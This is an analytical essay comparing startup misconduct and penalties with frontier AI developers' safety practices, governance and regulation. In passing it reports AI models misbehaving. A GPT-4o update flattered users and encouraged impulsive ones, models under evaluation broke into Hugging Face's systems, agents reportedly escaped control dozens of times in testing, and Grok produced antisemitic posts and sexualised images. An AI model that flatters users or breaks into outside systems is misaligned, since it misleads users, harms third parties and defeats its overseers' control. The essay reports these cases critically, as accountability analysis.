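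Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber disclosed the breach to the public a year later, after Dara Khosrowshahi had become chief executive.

A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. According to the criminal complaint, Sullivan had told Kalanick about the breach at the time, but prosecutors did not charge Kalanick. Uber paid $148m to settle with the states and avoided prosecution by admitting the facts and cooperating.

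### What the companies paid

Juul paid far more than any of the other startups, mostly in three sets of settlements. It agreed to pay $438.5m to 33 states and Puerto Rico in September 2022, a reported $1.7bn to families, school districts and others that December, and $462m to six states and the District of Columbia in April 2023. The total is about $2.6bn, or about $2.1bn if the December settlement was $1.2bn, as some reports say.

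The larger total, $2.6bn, is 7% of Juul's $38bn valuation and 20% of the $12.8bn that Altria paid for its stake. Nearly all of Altria's money had already gone to Juul's earlier shareholders and employees. If they still owned 65% of the company when it settled, their share of the cost would be about $1.7bn, leaving them with roughly $11bn of Altria's money. The settlements did not take back what Altria had paid them, but they lost most of the value of the shares they kept and would have been richer if Juul had avoided trouble.

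The other penalties were tiny compared with what the companies were worth. Zenefits had raised $500m in a single round, and its penalty was $11m. A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the company expects to gain from the offense. If regulators catch half of all offenders, an $11m penalty deters only companies that expect to gain less than $5.5m.

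Exposure of its misconduct cost Zenefits much more than the regulators' penalties did. In a 2016 settlement with investors, the company accepted a valuation of $2bn, down from $4.5bn the year before. The $2.5bn drop was more than 200 times the state penalties, although other problems at the company contributed to it. The risk of such a loss can deter misconduct, but only if executives expect the misconduct to be discovered.

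### Lawsuits against venture firms

Abraham Cable and Emily Strauss, law professors at UC Law San Francisco, studied lawsuits involving venture capital firms from 2014 to mid-2025. In *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that about 25% of the active firms in their sample faced at least one lawsuit. That share is higher than the industry's reputation for settling disputes privately would suggest, but it covers more than eleven years and includes lawsuits that failed.

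Larger, older venture firms were more likely to face lawsuits than small or new ones. Cable and Strauss think this is because the larger, older firms still have money when the startup has run out. In one of their examples, a former employee won a judgment against Teespring, a struggling startup, and allegedly found that it had sold its assets in a deal that benefited its investors. He then sued one of those investors, Hydrazine Capital, a fund affiliated with Sam Altman.

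The number of cases rose slowly along with venture investing, but the legal arguments changed quickly. When courts made one kind of claim harder to win, plaintiffs tried another. Securities-fraud claims increased after a wave of stock-market listings in 2014 and 2015, then declined. By the end of the period, nearly 40% of the lawsuits alleged breach of fiduciary duty, which generally means that directors or controlling investors put their own interests ahead of the company's.

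Cable and Strauss oppose making venture firms broadly responsible for policing startups. They credit the venture model, including its light monitoring of each company, with supporting much innovation, and fear that wider liability would force investors to change that model. They would hold a venture firm liable only if it actually controlled the startup or took part in the wrongdoing.

Cable and Strauss's argument is strongest for an investor with a small stake and no board seat. But light monitoring was part of what went wrong at Theranos and FTX, so the venture model's dependence on it is not a complete defence. Even their narrower rule might apply to a case like Juul's, where the plaintiffs alleged that investor-directors ran the company through an executive committee. The main types of claim they describe concern money, property and control of companies, not physical injury to customers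 or bystanders.

Investors who escaped legal liability could still lose heavily. Altria paid $12.8bn for its stake in Juul but valued it at $250m by the end of 2022. A few months later it gave up the shares in exchange for rights to some of Juul's heated-tobacco technology. It also agreed to pay $235m to settle its part of the vaping lawsuits.

Theranos's shareholders lost their entire investment, apart from a few who reached settlements. Rupert Murdoch reportedly sold his shares back to the company for $1 to claim the loss against tax. Walgreens sued Theranos to recover the $140m it had invested and reportedly accepted less than $30m. In 2023 Walgreens agreed to pay $44m, more than nine times what Theranos had refunded to customers in Arizona, to settle a lawsuit by people who had taken Theranos's tests. Walgreens denied wrongdoing.

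### Founders who raised money again

Adam Neumann was rich when he left WeWork. In 2021 SoftBank agreed to buy nearly $500m of his shares, about half the amount it had originally promised to buy. The following year Andreessen Horowitz put about $350m into Flow, his new housing company. The investment valued Flow at more than $1bn before it opened.

Travis Kalanick sold his remaining Uber shares by the end of 2019, for more than $2.5bn in total. By then he was running CloudKitchens, which rents out kitchens for delivery-only restaurants. Saudi Arabia's state investment fund put $400m into the company, and investors later valued it at $15bn.

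Parker Conrad founded Rippling, another personnel software company, the same year he left Zenefits. By May 2025 investors valued it at $16.8bn, almost four times Zenefits' peak valuation. Conrad's success with Rippling is the best argument for giving founders a second chance. His SEC settlement did not bar him from running another company.

None of the three had a criminal conviction, and their new investors knew their histories. WeWork's failure mainly hurt investors, who could decide whether to trust Neumann again. Some of the harm at Uber fell on passengers and other outsiders, who had no say in whether Kalanick got more money.

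Founders accused of fraud start new venture-backed companies about as often as similar founders who were never accused. In the corporate governance newsletter *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* (2026), Evan Epstein concludes that boards cannot rely on the market to correct misconduct later and need stronger oversight from the start.

### Pardons and commutations

Convicted founders have also received clemency. In March 2025 Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of Nikola, which had filmed a truck rolling downhill. A jury had convicted Milton of defrauding investors, and he was appealing against a four-year sentence. The pardon also ended prosecutors' attempt to have the court make him pay shareholders about $680m. Milton and his wife had given more than $1.8m to Trump's re-election effort.

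The same week, Trump commuted the sentence of Carlos Watson, the founder of the media startup Ozy, on the day Watson was due to begin nearly ten years in prison for fraud. Watson's co-founder had impersonated a YouTube executive on a call with Goldman Sachs, a potential investor.

Other pardons went to founders who had neglected checks meant to protect the public. The three founders of BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had pleaded guilty to failing to maintain controls against money laundering. Changpeng Zhao, founder of the much larger exchange Binance, had pleaded guilty to the same failure and served four months in prison. Trump pardoned the BitMEX founders in March 2025 and Zhao that October. The White House said the previous administration had prosecuted Zhao as part of a "war on cryptocurrency".

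Clemency can correct an unjust conviction or an excessive sentence. But if founders, particularly those with money and political connections, come to expect it, the threat of prison deters them less. Milton's pardon also took away a chance for his victims to be compensated. Presidents can pardon only federal crimes, so Trump could not have pardoned the Uber operator, who pleaded guilty under Arizona law.

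### Lying to investors and endangering the public

The longest prison sentences in these cases went to people who had lied about money, though Bankman-Fried had also stolen from customers and Balwani had also deceived patients. Ruthia He and Brody are the clearest exceptions, because their crimes included the unlawful prescribing itself. A dozen famous cases cannot show how often prosecutors act, and some people who misled investors received light penalties. The Zenefits case, for example, ended in civil settlements.

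The outcomes are better explained by whether prosecutors could prove that someone had lied. Sullivan hid a breach from a regulator, and Cruise filed a false report. Even after the two 737 MAX crashes, the charge against Boeing was conspiring to defraud its regulator. The only Boeing employee to stand trial, a pilot accused of misleading the regulator, was acquitted in 2022.

Lies are often easier to prove than recklessness. Holmes left reports with drug companies' logos on them, and each investor could say what they had paid. Cutting a test crew from two to one looks like ordinary management until someone dies, and even then a jury must decide whether it was criminal. Federal sentencing guidelines also base punishment for fraud largely on the amount lost, so a $100m investment counts far more than a blood test costing a few dollars.

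KQED's *Elizabeth Holmes sentenced to 11 years in prison for Theranos fraud* reported that criminal charges after a Silicon Valley company collapses were "nearly unheard of". Legal experts told KQED that Theranos was an exception because the lies were so blatant and health care is so heavily regulated.

American food and drug law lets prosecutors charge managers who had the authority to prevent a violation, without proving that they lied or even knew about it. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, to three months in jail after salmonella in their company's eggs made nearly 2,000 people ill. Both had pleaded guilty, and prosecutors agreed that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. No equally broad rule covers the managers of software companies or self-driving tests.

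This makes honesty with investors the safest legal course for a founder, even if the plan itself is dangerous. Telling investors about a risk makes it much harder for them to claim fraud later, but it doesn't protect the pedestrians exposed to that risk. The law can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because an internal study that finds a danger becomes evidence against the company if it then hides the danger. Civil lawsuits reduce this temptation, because a court can find a company negligent for failing to look. But the damages are normally paid by the company rather than the people who made the decision, who have often left or sold their shares by then.

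## How AI developers have behaved under pressure to release quickly

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also cut safety tests short and released products they later regretted. The evidence varies in strength. OpenAI has admitted some mistakes in writing, unnamed employees have described others to reporters, and ten American states have made accusations that no court has yet ruled on. The same companies have sometimes held models back or let outsiders inspect their work.

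### A week to test GPT-4o

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards hold when users try to bypass them. This testing takes time, partly because testers don't know in advance what they will find.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test the model. One employee said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the team that assesses catastrophic risks said a week had been enough to finish the tests, but called the timing "squeezed". OpenAI denied cutting corners.

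The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) goes further, alleging that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google and that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. But much of the complaint repeats press articles, so it does not independently confirm them. Florida claims first-hand knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. The complaint also gets at least one date wrong: OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power for research on controlling advanced AI in 2023, not 2022.

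Jan Leike, who helped lead that research, resigned the week GPT-4o came out and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His criticism is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation because he put his name to it, but he was describing the company's priorities in general, not the GPT-4o tests.

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had only days to assess some models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

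OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is plausible, since a company can reuse tests it has already built and so do as much testing in fewer days. But someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also said publicly that it had relatively little time to test o3, which OpenAI released that month.

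### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged those who were angry or impulsive. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI explained the mistake in detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During one stage of training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them on qualities such as accuracy and safety, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

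OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own together weakened the main score that had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.6, but lowering that share to 60% puts the flattering answer ahead, 7.2 to 6.4.

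Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It later described this as "the wrong call". On 28 April it began restoring the old version, and it promised to block future launches over doubts about a model's behaviour, even when test results looked good.

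OpenAI's account is unusually reliable because the company published it against its own interest. It is weaker evidence that the company rushed, since OpenAI did not mention a deadline or a rival. The company trusted a measure of popularity over its own experts, a tempting mistake for any business that wants more users.

### Safety reports that came late

Developers usually publish the results of their safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. In 2025, three developers released models without one.

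| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | About three weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at launch |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later |

Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and that the March release was only experimental, though the public could already use it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a promise of openness it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a report because it was not a frontier model. When a report comes late, outsiders cannot examine the test results before the public starts using the model, though the delay does not prove that the company skipped its tests.

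xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had more visible failures. The day before it launched Grok 4, an earlier version of Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI apologised and blamed a code change that had been active for 16 hours. In January 2026, regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations after Grok produced sexualised images of real women and of children at users' request. xAI restricted the feature that month. Opening an investigation is not the same as finding that a company broke the law, but the images themselves had appeared in public.

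### Ten states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for teenagers, while knowing that it could encourage suicide, help people plan violence and give dangerous medical advice. The complaint describes several suicides, as well as killings in Florida whose suspects had allegedly consulted ChatGPT. State law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10bn, but courts have a lot of discretion over such penalties.

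A federal judge has since sent Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own lawsuits on 14 October, also alleging that OpenAI misled people about how well it tests ChatGPT. Some ask the courts to restrict AI models that improve themselves unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight states use the same outside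 lawyers and that their complaints share long passages. The eight lawsuits therefore do not mean that eight separate investigations reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system could be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the incidents in the lawsuits may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

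OpenAI argues in private lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not legally a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The states' consumer-protection claims partly avoid that argument because they concern what OpenAI told the public. Proving that ChatGPT caused a death is harder, because chat records cannot show what the person would have done without it.

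California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is mainly about testing. In July, OpenAI (2026) had disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety and says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

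OpenAI said in October that its review had found nothing close to the July incident. Both statements could be true if most of the 80 cases were minor, but California says the company has refused to provide the details that would settle the question. The July break-in also shows that longer testing is not always safer. Like Uber's self-driving car, a powerful model can harm outsiders during testing, so the tests themselves need safeguards.

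### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

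Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. He may have signed them without reading that clause. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise. The documents and OpenAI's reversal leave little doubt that the policy existed.

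In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about other OpenAI agreements. They alleged that the company had made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards. The SEC had fined Monolith Resources for the same practice in 2023. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make disclosures.

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many AI risks involve conduct that is not yet illegal.

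The letter asked companies to stop punishing criticism, allow staff to criticise openly, and give them an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts. It also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed. This last request was the most difficult for companies, because it left employees to judge when internal reporting had failed. The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

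After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of states led by the Iowa Attorney General asked OpenAI to preserve its records and make sure that nobody suffered for reporting unlawful or harmful activity.

### Startups accused of faking their AI

Critics of frontier AI developers mostly accept that the models work and worry about what the models can do. Some smaller AI companies have faced a more basic accusation, also made against Theranos, that their technology did not do what the companies had told investors it did.

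Nate offered an app that was supposed to use AI to complete online purchases. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40m by claiming that the app worked without human help except in rare cases. They say the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand. The SEC also filed a civil case. The indictment does not establish that the allegations are true.

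Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft and Qatar's state investment fund, said its AI made building an app almost as easy as ordering a pizza. It entered insolvency proceedings in May 2025. Bloomberg reported that the company had told lenders to expect about $220m of revenue for 2024 and later cut the figure to about $55m. Bloomberg also reported that Builder.ai and the Indian company VerSe had billed each other for similar amounts to inflate sales, but VerSe denied this. Prosecutors in New York reportedly demanded Builder.ai's records.

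The reported problems with Builder.ai's revenue are much better supported than the popular story that its AI was really 700 Indian engineers pretending to be a chatbot. Former engineers have disputed that story, saying that the company openly employed many human programmers to build customers' apps and had also developed real AI tools.

In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold AI that took orders at drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by claiming that its product removed the need for human order-takers. In fact, workers abroad were helping with most orders. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid no penalty, partly because of its poor finances and its cooperation. The company was publicly traded when it made the claims, so these problems are not limited to private startups.

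### Models held back

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, in February 2019 but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in stages and the full one that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers called the delay a publicity stunt. GPT-2 looks harmless today, but OpenAI could not have known that in advance, and the staged release let it check for misuse before publishing the full model.

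Anthropic, an OpenAI rival founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, had a working version of its Claude chatbot by summer 2022 but held it back, saying it did not want to speed up a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took most of the market. Anthropic released Claude the following March. Waiting probably lost Anthropic customers, which makes its stated motive more believable, but it did not prevent the race.

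In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model with publicly downloadable weights, saying it needed more safety tests. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a company cannot recall them once others have copies. OpenAI released the model in August. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which gave those organisations time to repair their systems first. A limited release can also save scarce computing power and attract publicity, so safety may not have been Anthropic's only reason.

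### Safety frameworks and outside evaluators

Most frontier developers have also published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections under its framework because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

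But the companies write these frameworks themselves and can weaken them. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. The new version also allowed OpenAI to relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. It would first have to publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate protections, arguing that pausing would not make the world safer if competitors carried on. Both companies found it hard to keep commitments they had made on their own while competitors moved ahead.

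Outside evaluators are a stronger check on a company if it gives them inside access. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess how its models had behaved. Theranos, by contrast, would not let Walgreens's consultant into its laboratory.

METR also had access to internal Anthropic data. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

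Anthropic let METR examine sensitive evidence and publish an unfavourable conclusion. But it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this material could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research might worsen the race METR was trying to measure. But the redactions also mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important part of the assessment.

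## Which lessons apply to frontier AI developers

The lessons from Uber, Theranos and the other startups apply to AI developers only where the causes of those failures are also present. One clear difference is the amount of money raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic had raised about $141bn by October 2026. That is about 200 times what Theranos raised from late 2013 onwards, and far more than a venture fund could supply.

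### Investors who also sell computing power

Much of the money comes from chip makers and cloud companies, which rent out computing power. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40bn more to Anthropic, $10bn of it immediately and $30bn only if the company reaches certain milestones (Nolan, 2026). In late 2025 Microsoft had committed $5bn to Anthropic, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had committed $10bn. State investment funds from Singapore and Qatar have bought shares in Anthropic, and one from Abu Dhabi has backed OpenAI.

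Google and Nvidia don't have to close a fund within twelve years, so they can wait longer for a return than a venture firm can. But they also profit when AI companies buy more computing power, which gives them a second reason to want fast growth. Three-quarters of Google's new investment depends on milestones, which resemble the targets in a venture funding round.

Investors had little formal power over Anthropic even before it went public. Preferred shareholders elected one of its seven directors (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI is still private. Anthropic's listing gives its early investors a way to cash out, which removes one reason to hurry. It also exposes the company to quarterly profit forecasts, and Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at companies that only just met their forecasts.

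Computing commitments may now create more pressure than any investor does. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417bn in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800bn, against $131bn in hand before the listing. Spread evenly over ten years, the $800bn would come to $80bn a year. Fortune reported in November that the company's revenue was $17bn in the third quarter of 2026, which is $68bn at a yearly rate.

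WeWork had a similar problem with its long leases. Anthropic's revenue is growing much faster than WeWork's did, and the company brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Still, a company with commitments like these has to keep selling more, and holding back a model for safety reasons delays the revenue that pays for them. No study has yet measured whether such commitments lead AI developers to take more risks.

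### Investors don't check safety claims

Theranos's investors couldn't test the analyser themselves and were afraid of losing the deal if they asked too much.

A frontier developer would struggle to fake its technology as Theranos did. Anyone can test an AI model once its developer releases it, and customers would soon notice if it couldn't do what the company claimed. The AI shopping app Nate allegedly faked its technology for a while because customers saw only the finished purchase.

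Safety practices are much harder to check from outside. A researcher can try to make a released model explain how to build a weapon, but can't see how carefully the company tested the model, how well it protects the weights from theft, or what its unreleased models can do. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceding that even in safety reports hundreds of pages long, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

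Today's investors are better qualified than the families who backed Theranos, and that is a good reason to doubt that the lesson applies. Google builds its own frontier models, so it knows what to ask. It also has a lot to lose, since Nolan valued its stake in Anthropic at roughly $135bn in June. But Benchmark had a large stake in Uber and still did not act against Kalanick until scandal threatened the value of its shares. Investors have even less reason to worry about harm that falls only on outsiders.

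Amodei's remedy is to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun doing this. But the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic can still set its terms or end it.

### Backup protections slow a company down

Uber took the second employee out of its test cars so it could run more cars. No outsider had to approve the change, and the company feared losing to a rival.

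AI developers meet all three conditions. Safety tests take time, the companies write their own safety frameworks, and they fear falling behind. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Amodei has proposed a new safeguard to slow this process, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Dewi Gould and J Bostock tested both versions in a forecasting model made by the AI Futures Project, a research group. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The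 delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". The forecast depends on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, so the exact number of days is not very reliable. More encouragingly, if waiting sets a company back so little, it has less excuse to skip the testing it could do in that time. The difference between 14 days and 60 suggests how much less a company will do alone than it thinks all companies should do together.

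Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that applicants may praise a practice because they want the job. He also thinks that Anthropic's attempt to lead draws its rivals into a race for capability.

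A race to the top, in which companies compete on safety, probably works for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing a risk report. But Uber's passengers and recruits could not know how many people sat in a test car or whether anyone reviewed the recordings. AI companies likewise get little credit for protections that outsiders cannot see, and those are the easiest to cut.

### Acting first and asking permission later

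Uber launched in cities without the permits their rules required, but an AI developer in the United States needs no licence to release a model. The developer's situation is closer to Uber's in Arizona, where officials had chosen not to ask for safety information. Since August 2025, however, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

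AI developers trained models on copyrighted books before courts had ruled on whether that was legal. Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books while building its models. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training on books was legal but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5bn, about 0.8% of its $183bn valuation at the time.

Unlike Uber, which hid from inspectors, several AI companies have asked for regulation. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei said a federal law should require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a way to control the pace of development. He said the law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

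A month earlier, Politico had published a considerably weaker draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1bn in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

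The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would owe no deference to the department or outside evaluators and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

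Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence, and the companies they evaluate could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI. The rival FRONTIER Act would override them too, for three years in the June draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, but he thinks Anthropic's draft is better on company security and on models that escape control.

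Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new. He also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Uber also came to want laws that favored it. In 2016 voters in Austin, Texas, kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers, though Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8m campaigning against it. Both companies left the city, then returned a year later when Texas passed a state law that overrode the rule. A federal law could similarly free AI developers from stronger state laws.

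Nevertheless, a company that publicly asks for limits on itself behaves very differently from one that shows inspectors a fake app. Voters and officials can read Amodei's essay and decide whether they agree, which is what Kang's defence of Uber requires, but they could read the draft bill only because somebody leaked it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but argues that the head of the company winning the race shouldn't decide how to regulate it.

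### Founders, trustees and a foundation

Nobody could outvote Elizabeth Holmes at Theranos or Adam Neumann at WeWork. Anthropic's seven co-founders own a separate company that holds a single special Anthropic share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The share pays no dividends, and issuing new stock can't dilute it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and keep the same say.

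No single founder has the power Elizabeth Holmes had at Theranos, because most of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the share. If they can't, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's. The share disappears once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

The founders' share also decides only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. It has five seats for trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October its members were the heads of a global health charity and a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good governance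 rather than AI safety. Theranos also had distinguished directors who knew little about its field, blood testing, and they did not help its patients. Anthropic's trustees have a different role, however, because they elect directors and do not sit on the board.

OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Anthropic is one too, and the directors of both must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial business and can appoint or remove every director. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

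| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The trust chooses four of seven; the founders' share decides the other three | The foundation chooses all of them |
| Who decides whether to release a model | Not clear from the prospectus | The chief executive or someone he designates |
| Who can stop a release | Not clear from the prospectus | The foundation's safety committee |

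Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they would often be checking their own decisions. But the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only the foundation.

OpenAI has shown that a board's legal power over a company may not be enough to control it. Its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety. Even so, a board that tried to stop a dangerous release could face a similar revolt, particularly if employees' shares would lose value.

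Founder control might also make an AI company safer, since investors with power at Juul did not use it to protect teenagers. Anthropic's founders say they need protection from shareholders who might put profit first. If the founders would put safety ahead of profit, weakening their control could remove a check on those shareholders.

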